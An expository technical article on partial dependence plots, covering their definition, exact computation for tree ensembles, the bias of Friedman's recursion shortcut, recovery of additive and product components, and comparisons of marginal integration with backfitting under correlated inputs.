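# Partial dependence as a way to recover part of a learned function, and its bias when inputs are correlated

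## Fitted models and how partial dependence is computed

Partial dependence describes how the average prediction of a statistical or machine learning model changes with one input or a small group of inputs. An analyst sets the chosen inputs to fixed values, leaves the other inputs as they occur in the data, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve, the partial dependence plot. Friedman (2001) introduced the method in *Greedy function approximation* to help people understand models with too many inputs to plot. It has since spread well beyond statistics. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, mention its use in studies of freshwater eels, voter mobilisation and criminal justice.

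Many people who draw a partial dependence curve want it to describe both the model and the world. Under certain conditions, the curve recovers one part of the function that generated the data, up to a constant. The main obstacle is correlation between the inputs. If two inputs rise and fall together, holding one fixed while varying the other over its full range produces combinations that rarely occur, where the model may predict poorly.

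### The true function and the fitted model

Each case in a population has inputs x = (x₁, …, x_p) and an outcome y. The true function f gives the mean outcome among cases with the same inputs, f(x) = E[y | x], where E is the average over the population. Individual outcomes vary around f(x) because of noise. An analyst cannot observe f directly and has only a sample of n cases, called the training data. A learning method, or learner, uses this sample to produce a prediction function called the fitted model, f̂.

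Linear regression predicts with a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, using the weights that minimize the squared errors on the training data. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine decision trees. A decision tree sends each case through a series of threshold comparisons, such as whether age is below 40, until it reaches a leaf, and all cases in the same leaf receive the same prediction. A random forest grows many trees independently on randomly varied versions of the training data and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their predictions. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the prediction error. The weights in a linear regression show the effect of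 each input, but forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no formula that a person could usefully read, so analysts use summaries such as partial dependence.

### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

x_S denotes the selected inputs, whose effect the analyst wants, and x_C denotes the remaining inputs. The joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of values of all the inputs. The marginal distribution of x_C gives the frequency of each value of x_C regardless of x_S. The conditional distribution of x_C gives the frequency of each value among cases that share a particular value of x_S. For example, if x_S is height and x_C is weight, the marginal distribution of weight covers all adults, while the conditional distribution at a height of 150 cm covers only adults of that height, very few of whom weigh 110 kg.

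Two inputs are independent if the conditional distribution is the same at every value of x_S, in which case it equals the marginal distribution. Otherwise they are dependent. Correlation is narrower and measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two inputs follow a straight line. Correlated inputs are always dependent, but inputs can also be dependent when their correlation is zero. For example, if x₁ is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and x₂ is the square of x₁, the correlation is zero even though x₁ determines x₂ completely. Any kind of dependence matters for partial dependence, but much of the literature uses the term "correlated inputs", partly because simulations tend to draw inputs from a joint normal distribution, where zero correlation implies independence.

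### Definition and algorithm

Friedman defined the partial dependence (PD) of a fitted model on the selected inputs as the expected prediction when x_S is fixed and x_C follows its marginal distribution:

PD(x_S) = E over x_C of f̂(x_S, x_C) = ∫ f̂(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

Here p(x_C) is the marginal density of the remaining inputs. Since nobody knows this density, the estimate uses the n observed rows in its place, with x_C,i for the remaining inputs of row i:

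estimated PD(x_S) = (1/n) Σ f̂(x_S, x_C,i), summing over the rows i = 1, …, n

Friedman deliberately averaged the predictions over the marginal distribution of the other inputs, rather than their conditional distribution given x_S. The conditional average uses only cases that have the value x_S, so it also picks up what Friedman called "apparent dependencies induced solely by the associations" between the inputs. Suppose a model is given height and weight but uses only weight to predict blood pressure. Its average prediction would be higher among tall people than among short people, because tall people weigh more. The PD for height would be flat, because the model doesn't use height.

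For a single selected input, the computation runs as follows.

1. Choose a grid of values for the selected input.
2. Copy the dataset and overwrite the column of the selected input with the first grid value, in every row. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the fitted model on the altered copy, which gives n predictions.
4. Average the n predictions. This is the estimated PD at that grid value.
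5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values and join the points.

The user chooses the grid. By default, the function *sklearn.inspection.partial_dependence* in the Python library scikit-learn takes 100 values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the selected input, which keeps the curve out of the tails, where data are sparse. A common recommendation is to place the grid points at quantiles, so that more of them fall where the data are dense. The rows used for the average may come from the training data or from data not used in training. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared the two in simulations and found that the difference in bias was negligible and that the larger number of rows usually available in the training data mattered more.

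### A worked example with four rows

Let the fitted model be f̂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and let the data consist of the four rows (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The selected input is x₁ and the grid is 0, 1, 2, 3. Overwriting x₁ and keeping the four observed values of x₂ gives sixteen predictions:

| x₁ set to | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | Average (PD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
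| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 9 |

The PD is a straight line, 1.5 + 2.5x₁. The term x₁ contributes 1 to the slope, and the product x₁x₂ contributes 1.5, the mean of x₂. *Model Interpretation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, for a function β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂, the PD for x₁ has slope β₁ + β₁₂μ₂, where μ₂ is the mean of x₂.

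Of the 16 pairs in the table, only the four on the diagonal occur in the data, and their predictions are 0, 3, 8 and 15. The conditional average would use only these four predictions and rise from 0 to 15, whereas the PD rises from 1.5 to 9. The formula for f̂ is given in this example, so it supplies a value for any pair. A learner trained on only the four rows of data could not have distinguished f̂ from x₁² + 2x₁, which makes the same four predictions but has a different PD.

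### Individual curves, centring and pairs of inputs

Each of the four x₂ columns in the table gives the prediction for one data row as x₁ changes. Goldstein and colleagues named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and proposed plotting them together with their average, the PD. In the example, the curve for a row with a given x₂ is x₂ + (1 + x₂)x₁, so the four curves have slopes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The slopes differ because x₁ and x₂ interact, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Without interactions involving x₁, the curves would differ only in height.

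An average can hide an interaction altogether. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows from

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and the three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of y in x₂ is therefore −5 for half the cases and +5 for the other half. They fitted a gradient boosting model and found a PD for x₂ that was close to flat, as if x₂ did not matter. The ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. The same thing happens in less contrived data. In a random forest for house prices in Boston, the PD for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

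ICE curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also centre each curve by subtracting its value at a reference point, usually the lowest observed value of the selected input. In the four-row example with reference point 0, all the curves then start at zero and reach 3, 6, 9 and 12 at x₁ = 3. Centring a PD curve means subtracting a single constant, which doesn't change the curve's shape, but conventions for that constant differ. Heiß and colleagues subtract the mean of the curve over the distribution of the selected input, which is 5.25 in the example. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, subtract the model's mean prediction over the data, which is 6.5. The two constants are equal if the selected and remaining inputs are independent.

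x_S can contain more than one input. The joint PD for two inputs is a surface instead of a curve, computed by fixing both inputs and averaging over the rest. scikit-learn's user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, shows such a surface for temperature and humidity in a model of bicycle rentals. Above 20 degrees Celsius, the predicted number of rentals depends mainly on humidity, while at lower temperatures it depends on both inputs. Subtracting the two single-input PDs from the joint PD and adding back the mean prediction isolates the interaction. At the pair (3,3) in the four-row example, this gives 15 − 9 − 9 + 6.5 = 3.5.

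### Exact methods for tree ensembles

The algorithm above works for any model, but it needs a full pass over the data for every grid value. A curve of 100 points for each of 397 inputs, on a dataset of 472,432 rows, takes almost 19 billion predictions. Covering every pair of inputs takes far more, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, and the grid for each pair has the square of the number of points used for one input. Averaging over a random subset of the rows is faster but less accurate. Some methods use the structure of the model instead, and for ensembles of trees this gives the exact average much faster.

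A leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the space of inputs, with an upper and a lower limit on each. A row receives the leaf's prediction c if it falls inside the box. The PD of the tree is therefore a sum over its leaves:

PD(x_S) = Σ c · [x_S lies within the leaf's limits] · (share of rows whose x_C lies within the leaf's limits)

The bracket is again 1 or 0. The share in the last factor does not depend on the grid value, so the rows need not be recounted for each one. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in its algorithm, FastPD. FastPD first sends the data through each tree. For each leaf, and for each subset of the inputs on the path to that leaf, it stores the rows that would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on that subset. To evaluate the PD at a new point, it then only has to walk through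 the tree and look up the stored counts. Its running time grows with the number of data rows plus the number of evaluation points, while that of the direct method grows with their product. In a test with seven inputs, 20 trees and 8,000 rows that served as both data and evaluation points, the direct method took 13,722 seconds to compute the PDs for all subsets of inputs, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds to compute the same values.

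FastPD can scale poorly to deep trees because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input a tree uses, and in the worst case so do the time and memory. Woodelf++, by Wettenstein and colleagues, treats each path from root to leaf separately. A tree six levels deep can split on 63 different inputs, but each path uses at most six. The method turns each path into a short logical formula over that path's inputs, then computes the PD by evaluating these formulas with the selected input at its grid value and all the others drawn from the data. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the approaches on two large public datasets, one on payment fraud and one on network intrusions with 4.9 million rows, using models of 100 trees with a maximum depth of six.

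| Task | scikit-learn, direct method | FastPD | Woodelf++, ordinary processor | Woodelf++, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud data, each input at 100 values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 s | 14.8 s | 9 s |
| Fraud data, each pair at 5 × 5 values | 35 days (estimate) | 130 s | 19 s | 25 s |
| Intrusion data, each input at 100 values | 17 hours (estimate) | 519 s | 96.2 s | 33.6 s |
| Intrusion data, each pair at 5 × 5 values | 9 days (estimate) | 568 s | 95.2 s | 37.5 s |

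For ordinary curves and surfaces, most of the speedup comes from using the tree structure, which FastPD already does. The two exact methods, FastPD and Woodelf++, differ enormously in speed only when computing interactions of every order. On the fraud data, Woodelf++ computed all of these in 275 seconds, while FastPD would take an estimated 2.9 million years.

When evaluation takes little compute, the grid can include every split threshold, so there is no need to choose grid points. A tree ensemble's prediction changes only where an input crosses one of these thresholds, so they capture the whole curve. Wettenstein and colleagues give the example of a fraud model that reacts to an annual salary left at a form's default of 60,000. A grid of 1,000 points might miss the spike at that single value. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 thresholds reproduced the curve exactly, while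 100 evenly spaced values did not.

### Friedman's shortcut and what it estimates

Fast computation for trees is older than these methods. Friedman described a weighted walk through the tree that requires only the number of training rows that went each way at each split, not the data itself. The walk starts at the root with weight 1. At a split on a selected input, it follows the branch that fits the grid value and keeps the weight. At a split on a remaining input, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the fraction of the node's training rows that went that way. The result is the weighted average of the predictions in the leaves it reaches.

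Friedman presented this as a way to compute the PD itself, but Liu and colleagues showed that it generally does not give the PD when inputs are dependent. The PD's definition uses the share of all rows that have a given x_C, whereas the fractions at a node deep in the tree are computed only from the rows that passed the earlier splits, and some of those splits may have been on the selected input.

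Their proof relies on an example with two inputs, each of which can be low or high. The model predicts 10 if both are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. Among 2,500 rows, 500 are low on both inputs, 1,500 are high on both, and each of the two mixed combinations has 250. The PD for x₁ at its low value uses the x₂ values from all the rows, of which 750 are low and 1,750 are high, so the PD is (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5)/2,500 = −0.5.

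The model can be written as a tree that splits on x₁ at the root and on x₂ below it. The walk follows the low branch for x₁ to a node that saw 750 training rows, 500 with low x₂ and 250 with high x₂. It returns (500 × 10 − 250 × 5)/750 = 5, which is the conditional average, the mean prediction among rows with low x₁. A tree that splits on x₂ first makes identical predictions everywhere, but the walk then uses the fractions 750/2,500 and 1,750/2,500 at the root and returns −0.5, the correct PD. In larger trees the shortcut returns a blend of marginal and conditional averaging, and the order of the splits determines the proportions. More data do not remove the error, because the result for the tree that splits on x₁ first converges to 5 as the number of rows grows.

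If the inputs are independent, the fractions at every node approach the marginal ones, so the shortcut converges to the PD. It is noisier than the exact average because deep nodes hold few rows. For an ensemble of trees with one split each, the shortcut is exact because every fraction comes from the root.

Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark datasets, broke each model into single-input effects and interactions, and measured the average size of the largest ones. Compared with the exact calculation, Friedman's shortcut misstated at least one of these sizes by more than 30% in 33 datasets. Exact averaging over only 100 rows made errors that large in 9 datasets, and averaging over 50 rows did so in 18. So by this measure, the shortcut caused more error than discarding nearly all the data. In a model of income from census records, under the exact calculation, an interaction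 slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age and had an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives of that age. The shortcut estimated this interaction as zero for both.

Many published curves probably come from the shortcut, because common software uses it by default. In scikit-learn, it is called "recursion" and is the default for the tree models that support it, although according to the user guide it and the direct method "will likely disagree" when inputs are correlated. The R packages gbm and pdp also use it, according to the web page *Partial Dependence Trees*. Speed used to be a good reason to use the shortcut. On the fraud data, with five grid values per input, it took 3.3 seconds in scikit-learn, while the direct method took almost an hour. Woodelf++ now computes the exact answer in 14.5 seconds, so there is little reason to use the approximation when inputs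 are dependent.

### Three possible targets

Even an exact calculation does not settle whether the curve estimates the PD of the fitted model f̂, the PD of the true function f, or a component of f.

The PD of f̂ is the easiest target to estimate. The model is known, so the sample is needed only to estimate the distribution of the remaining inputs. With rows that the learner did not train on, the estimate is unbiased, and Heiß and colleagues showed that its variance at any grid value is the variance of the ICE curves there divided by n. For centred curves, this variance comes entirely from interactions, so it is zero if the model has no interactions involving the selected input. Unlikely combinations of inputs cause no error here, because the aim is to describe what the model does, including far from the data. Someone auditing a credit-scoring model, for example, may want this description.

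The PD of f is defined the same way, with the true function f in place of f̂. Goldstein and colleagues describe the usual estimate of it as a twofold approximation, since f̂ replaces f and the sample replaces the distribution. Molnar, Freiesleben and König split the error from using f̂ in place of f into systematic bias and the variation that comes from training on a different sample. They proposed refitting the model several times to measure that variation, but refitting cannot reveal an error that every fit shares. Heiß and colleagues showed that when the PD is computed on held-out rows, its bias is the model's bias averaged over the marginal distribution of x_C, and that average includes input combinations that the training data did not cover. Liu and colleagues hold that data identify the PD of f only if the inputs are independent or the analyst adds assumptions, such as a known parametric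 form, that determine f where there are no observations.

A component of f is a term that uses only the selected inputs, such as f_S in f(x) = f_S(x_S) + f_C(x_C). Scientists often mean this when they ask for "the effect" of an input, and it is the hardest target for the method to recover. For a sum of this kind, the PD of f equals the component plus a constant. With interactions, the two can differ by more than a constant, even if f is known perfectly. If the formula in the four-row example were the true function, the term that uses x₁ alone would be x₁, with a slope of 1, while the PD would have a slope of 2.5. The same function would have a PD with slope 1 in a population where x₂ averaged zero, so the PD depends on the population as well as on f.

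## When partial dependence recovers a component of the function

If the true function is a sum, f_S(x_S) + f_C(x_C), its partial dependence on x_S equals f_S plus a constant. If it is a product, f_S(x_S) · f_C(x_C), its partial dependence on x_S is proportional to f_S. Both results have short, similar proofs and hold even when the inputs are correlated. They apply to the true function, so partial dependence computed from a fitted model also includes that model's errors.

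### Sums

For the four-line proof, let f(x) = f_S(x_S) + f_C(x_C), fix the selected inputs at a value a, and let X_C be a random draw of the remaining inputs from their marginal distribution.

1. PD(a) = E[f(a, X_C)], by the definition of partial dependence.
2. PD(a) = E[f_S(a) + f_C(X_C)], substituting the sum for f.
3. PD(a) = f_S(a) + E[f_C(X_C)], because f_S(a) is a single number once a is fixed, so it comes out of the average.
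4. PD(a) = f_S(a) + c, where c = E[f_C(X_C)]. This c is the same for every a, because X_C has the same distribution whatever a is.

None of these lines uses the joint distribution of x_S and x_C, so the result holds however strongly the inputs are correlated. Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2025) point this out in *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems forecasting* and give an example where it matters. Their function is f = −0.5x₀ + x₁, with normal inputs of mean zero, where x₀ has variance 2 and its covariance with x₁ is 2.25. Among cases with x₀ = a, the average of x₁ is (2.25/2)a = 1.125a, so the conditional average of f is −0.5a + 1.125a = 0.625a. This average slopes upwards even though x₀ lowers the outcome, whereas the PD has the correct slope of −0.5.

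The proof assumes that f has a definite value at every pair (a, x_C) and that the sum holds there too. If x₂ always equalled x₁, the functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ would agree on every case in the population, but their PDs for x₁ would have slopes of 1, 2 and 0. In principle, this problem disappears when the inputs are jointly normal with a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, because every combination then has positive density and an unlimited sample would determine f everywhere.

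For an additive function, Chèze, Poggi and Portier show in *Partial and Recombined Estimators for Nonlinear Additive Models* that averaging over any fixed distribution of x_C, not just the marginal, gives f_S plus a constant. Only the constant depends on the distribution. The distribution can cover just part of the range of x_C, or put all its weight on one row, in which case the result is that row's ICE curve. Every ICE curve of an additive function is therefore f_S shifted up or down. The weights must be the same for every a, but in the conditional average they change with a.

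Chèze and colleagues use this fact to check whether a function is additive. They divide the range of the remaining inputs into regions, average within each region and compare the curves. If f is a sum, the curves differ only in height. A curve with a different shape shows where additivity fails. They applied the method to ozone concentrations in the Paris area.

Interactions within the group of selected inputs do no harm. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, illustrate this with a standard test function,

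f = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄,

whose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. With x₀ and x₁ both selected, the PD is 10 sin(πx₀x₁) plus a constant, which works out at 20/12 + 5 + 2.5, or about 9.17. With x₀ alone selected, f is no longer a sum of the required kind. Leaving out the constant, the PD becomes 10(1 − cos πx₀)/(πx₀), which climbs to about 7.2 at x₀ = 0.74 and then dips to 6.4 at x₀ = 1. The individual curves look quite different. At x₁ = 0.5 the sine term rises all the way to 10, and at x₁ = 1 it reaches 10 halfway and falls back to zero.

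### Products

Now let f(x) = f_S(x_S) · f_C(x_C). The same steps give

PD(a) = E[f_S(a) · f_C(X_C)] = f_S(a) · E[f_C(X_C)].

f_S(a) is again a fixed number, so it factors out of the average. The PD is the component multiplied by the mean of the other term, and this proof also does not assume that the inputs are independent.

In one of their test problems, Claes and colleagues (2026) use f_S = 15x₀³cos(πx₀) and f_C = (x₁ − 1)²/2, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.5. The factor follows from expanding the square:

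E[(x₁ − 1)²/2] = (E[x₁²] − 2E[x₁] + 1)/2 = (0.5 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

The PD for x₀ is therefore 0.75 · 15x₀³cos(πx₀) = 11.25x₀³cos(πx₀), which has the right shape but three quarters of the height. The covariance of 0.25 between the two inputs doesn't affect the PD, though it would affect the conditional average. If the inputs are jointly normal, x₁ has mean 0.5a and variance 0.375 among cases with x₀ = a, so the factor of 0.75 becomes ((0.5a − 1)² + 0.375)/2. This is 1.31 at a = −1 and 0.31 at a = 1, so the conditional average's curve is lopsided.

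Knowing f_S up to an unknown factor is less informative than knowing it up to an unknown constant. When f is a sum, the PD gives the exact difference in outcome between two values of x_S, with the other inputs held fixed. When f is a product, the PD gives only the ratio of f_S at the two values, and the difference in outcome depends on x_C. In that case, a negative E[f_C] turns the PD curve upside down relative to f_S.

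Sums and products are both special cases of f = f_S(x_S) · g(x_C) + h(x_C). The PD of such a function is E[g] · f_S + E[h]. The function in the four-row example, x₁ · (1 + x₂) + x₂, has this form.

### Cancellation, overlap and the missing constant

If the factor E[f_C] is zero, the component vanishes from the PD. For f = x₁x₂ with x₂ of mean zero, the PD for x₁ is x₁ · E[x₂] = 0. Each ICE curve is a straight line with slope x₂, and the slopes cancel in the average, as they did in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. Making x₂ more variable makes the individual slopes steeper but leaves the PD flat. The PD's slope is the mean of x₂, so a small shift in that mean away from zero tilts the PD gently up or down. When effects nearly cancel, even the sign of the slope may therefore be a poor guide to individual cases. The conditional average doesn't recover the individual lines either. If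 both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, it is ρx₁², a parabola that matches none of them.

Overlap is a different difficulty. Claes and colleagues (2025) consider the function

f = 0.2x₀² + sin(1.5x₀) + x₁,

in a setting where a scientist knows that a term of the form βx₀² belongs in f and wants to estimate β. The rest of the function also depends on x₀, through the sine. The PD for x₀ is 0.2x₀² + sin(1.5x₀) plus the mean of x₁, so it contains both terms together. The wanted term is 0.2 at x₀ = 1 and at x₀ = −1, whereas the PD, with x₁ of mean zero, is about 1.20 at the first point and −0.80 at the second.

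The PD recovers everything in f that depends on x₀ alone. No averaging method could separate the two terms within it, because f does not determine the split. f can also be written as 0.3x₀² + (sin(1.5x₀) − 0.1x₀²) + x₁, and someone who started from that formula would call 0.3x₀² the component. Dividing the PD further requires outside knowledge, such as a scientific reason to keep the second term small.

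Partial dependence (PD) recovers f_S only up to a constant, because adding 7 to f_S and subtracting 7 from f_C leaves f_S + f_C unchanged. Even perfect knowledge of f would not determine the level of f_S. Statisticians usually fix the level by requiring f_S to average zero over the population and keeping a separate overall constant. Chèze and colleagues, for example, write one of their components as x² − 1 instead of x², because x² has mean 1 for a standard normal input. The values of f_S depend on this convention, but differences such as f_S(3) − f_S(1) do not. For a product, the scale of f_S is also arbitrary, since doubling f_S and halving f_C changes nothing. If one of a formula's parameters is an additive constant, it cannot be separated from the average of the other terms using the PD.

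### Main effects and interactions

Most functions are neither sums nor products, but PDs can still split any function into terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. Write PD₁ for the PD on x₁, PD₁₂ for the joint PD on x₁ and x₂, and PD₀ for the mean of f over the population, with no inputs selected. The terms are

g₁ = PD₁ − PD₀,

g₁₂ = PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂ + PD₀,

g₁₂₃ = PD₁₂₃ − PD₁₂ − PD₁₃ − PD₂₃ + PD₁ + PD₂ + PD₃ − PD₀.

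The term g₁ is the main effect of x₁, and the others are interactions. The term for any group S of inputs is the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · PD_T over all subsets T of S, where the bars denote the number of inputs in a group. This inclusion-exclusion formula takes the joint PD of the group and removes what smaller groups already account for. Wettenstein and colleagues call the results partial dependence interaction values.

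The terms for a group of inputs and all its subsets add up to the group's PD. For a group of two inputs, PD₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₁₂ = PD₁₂, because the other PDs cancel. The PD of all the inputs is f itself, since no inputs are left to average over, so the full set of terms adds up to f exactly. With d inputs, there are 2ᵈ terms.

In the four-row example, PD₀ is 6.5, and the terms are

g₁ = 2.5x₁ − 5,

g₂ = 2.5x₂ − 5,

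g₁₂ = (x₁ − 1.5)(x₂ − 1.5) + 1.25.

At (3,3), each main effect is 2.5 and the interaction is 3.5. Adding these to the constant 6.5 gives 15, the value of f. The 1.25 in the interaction is the covariance of x₁ and x₂, which is also why each main effect averages −1.25. If the inputs were independent, both main effects and the interaction would average zero.

The main effect of x₁ has a slope of 2.5, although x₁ on its own has a coefficient of 1 in the formula. The coefficient describes the effect of x₁ when x₂ = 0, and the zero point of x₂ is often arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we record z = x₂ − 1.5 instead of x₂, the same function becomes 1.5 + 2.5x₁ + z + x₁z. The coefficient of x₁ is now 2.5, while the main effect from the PD is still 2.5. When interactions are present, a main effect is the effect of an input averaged over the population's values of the other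 inputs, whatever their units or origin. It may therefore be wrong for another population, even if f has not changed.

Correlation does not create interactions in this decomposition. If f = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the formula for g₁₂ gives exactly zero for any joint distribution. This would not hold if conditional averages replaced the PDs. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs of correlation ρ, the conditional average given x₁ is (1 + ρ)x₁, and the same formula gives a spurious interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂).

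The decomposition also connects PDs with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a single prediction among the inputs. As Wettenstein and colleagues note, the Shapley value of an input is a weighted sum of all the terms that involve it. The weights split each interaction equally among its inputs. At the pair (3,3), x₁ and x₂ therefore each get 2.5 + 3.5/2 = 4.25. These add up to 8.5, the difference between the prediction of 15 and the mean of 6.5.

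### Marginal integration in statistics

Statisticians worked out the additive result several years before Friedman introduced partial dependence. They were studying additive models,

y = μ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + noise,

where μ is a constant and the shapes of the components are unknown. Chèze and colleagues credit three independent sources for the idea of estimating one component by averaging over the other inputs: Auestad and Tjøstheim in 1994, Newey in 1994, and Linton and Nielsen (1995), in *A kernel method of estimating structured nonparametric regression based on marginal integration*. Linton and Nielsen's method covers products as well as sums.

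Marginal integration starts by fitting a smoother on all the inputs at once, typically a kernel smoother. A kernel smoother predicts the outcome at a point by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, with weights that fall with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth. The smoother does not assume that f is additive. The analyst then computes the smoother's estimated PD for x₁ and subtracts the mean outcome. Friedman wanted to describe a complicated model, whereas the earlier statisticians assumed that the true function was additive and wanted to recover its components.

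The averaging step was attractive because it reduces how much extra inputs slow the fall in error as the sample grows. *Finite sample performance of kernel-based regression methods for non-parametric additive models* (Martins-Filho and Yang, 2007) cites Stone's results on how fast the best possible estimator's error shrinks with the sample size n. For a general function of d inputs, the error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s + d)), where s measures the function's smoothness. For the components of an additive function, it shrinks like n^(−s/(2s + 1)), regardless of d. With s = 2 and five inputs, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data in the general case and about 6 times as much in the additive case. Linton and Nielsen showed that marginal integration achieves the faster rate for two inputs, even though its first step estimates a general function. With many inputs and realistic sample sizes,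 however, a poor first-step estimate still makes the result less accurate.

### Comparison with backfitting

The main alternative to marginal integration is backfitting, which assumes from the start that the function is a sum of components, one for each input. It begins with rough estimates of the components. To update one, it subtracts the others from the outcome and smooths the remainder against that component's input. It cycles through the inputs until the estimates converge.

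Martins-Filho and Yang describe backfitting and marginal integration as ways to find the additive function closest to a fitted surface. To measure closeness, backfitting weights each combination of inputs by how often it occurs (the joint distribution), while marginal integration weights it by the product of the marginal distributions, as if the inputs were independent. Backfitting estimates f₁(x₁) as the conditional average of the surface, minus the conditional average of the other component, minus the overall mean. It therefore starts from the average that Friedman rejected and removes the part that comes from associations between the inputs. It never has to evaluate the surface at combinations that do not occur.

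If the surface is exactly additive, marginal integration and backfitting return the same components. Otherwise, their results can differ sharply. For f = x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.8, marginal integration gives a flat line for each input, while backfitting with unlimited data gives 0.49(x² − 1) for each. These parabolas improve predictions for typical cases because x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign, which makes their product positive. But the parabolas depend on the correlation and would vanish without it, so they don't show what happens when x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed.

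When the true function is additive, the important difference between the methods is how well they work in finite samples with correlated inputs. Chèze and colleagues show how marginal integration deteriorates, using data simulated from y = (x₁² − 1) + x₂/2 + noise and from a second model that adds a third component, the square root of |x₃| minus its mean. The inputs were standard normal, with a correlation of either 0.2 or 0.8 between every pair, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They simulated ten datasets for each setting, with sample sizes of 200, 800 and 2,000. With two inputs and a correlation of 0.2, 200 cases were enough for satisfactory estimates. With two inputs, a correlation of 0.8 and 800 cases, the estimates were good only between −1 and 1. With three inputs and a correlation of 0.8, the estimates were poor even with 2,000 cases, especially beyond ±2.

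The pattern is plausible because, when the inputs are strongly correlated, marginal integration averages mostly over places where the smoother has hardly any data. At a correlation of 0.8, about 95% of the cases with x₁ = 2 have x₂ between 0.4 and 2.8, but only 34% of the x₂ values that marginal integration combines with x₁ = 2 lie in that range. At a correlation of 0.2, 93% of those values lie in the corresponding range.

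In 1999, Sperlich, Linton and Härdle compared how the two methods perform in finite samples in *Integration and backfitting methods in additive models*. Chèze and colleagues report that the three found many similarities and saw integration as particularly useful for estimating the components rather than the whole function. Later comparisons are less favourable to integration. Martins-Filho and Yang tested four types of estimator on additive functions of two inputs, choosing the bandwidths by the same criterion for each, and classic backfitting performed best overall. They also note that integration becomes less efficient as the correlation between the inputs rises, because it needs predictions at many points outside the sample.

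Integration can be much less accurate than smooth backfitting, a later variant of backfitting from Mammen, Linton and Nielsen. In simulations by Bissantz, Dette and colleagues (2015), reported in *Smooth backfitting in additive inverse regression*, integration had at least twice the integrated mean squared error, which is the squared error averaged over the range of the inputs. Their setting was harder than ordinary regression because the function was observed only after being blurred, so the factor of two may not carry over. But Nielsen and Sperlich (2005), in *Smooth backfitting in practice*, also found smooth backfitting less affected by sparse data and strong correlation in ordinary regression.

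All this favours backfitting when the analyst is confident that the function is additive. Martins-Filho and Yang simulated only additive functions, so their ranking does not cover other cases. They cite an earlier simulation study in which integration was more robust when the additive model was wrong. Integration also works with any fitted surface, including one already built for prediction, while backfitting requires a new model.

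Mammen and colleagues describe a method by Linton that combines the two approaches. It takes the components from marginal integration as starting values and then runs one round of backfitting, which is enough to remove the loss of efficiency in large samples. Chèze and colleagues instead keep the integration step and change its weights. In their two-input example with a correlation of 0.8, they split x₂ into four intervals and computed a separate curve for x₁ from each. The curve from the lowest interval, where x₂ was below −0.8, was accurate for x₁ between −2 and 0.4, where most of that interval's cases lay, and very poor elsewhere. Ordinary integration gives all four curves equal weight at every value of x₁, so the inaccurate parts distort the average. Once their constants are aligned, the curves all estimate the same component, so the weights can vary with x₁ and be larger for curves that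 have data nearby.

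## Why correlated inputs bias estimates from a fitted model

The proofs for sums and products use the values of the true function at every combination of inputs, including combinations that rarely or never occur. A fitted model also gives a value for every combination, but that value depends mostly on how the learner extrapolates where there are no data nearby. PD gives these values the same weight as values at combinations with data nearby. If the inputs are correlated, a model can therefore predict very well and still have a PD far from that of the true function.

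### Equal predictions, different curves

When x₁ = x₂ in every case, the data cannot determine the partial dependence (PD), as with the functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ above. If the mean outcome equals the common value of the two inputs, any model of the form cx₁ + (1 − c)x₂ predicts equally well, and its PD for x₁ has slope c. This slope is 1 for the model x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.5 for (x₁ + x₂)/2, but c can be any number, including 50 or −50.

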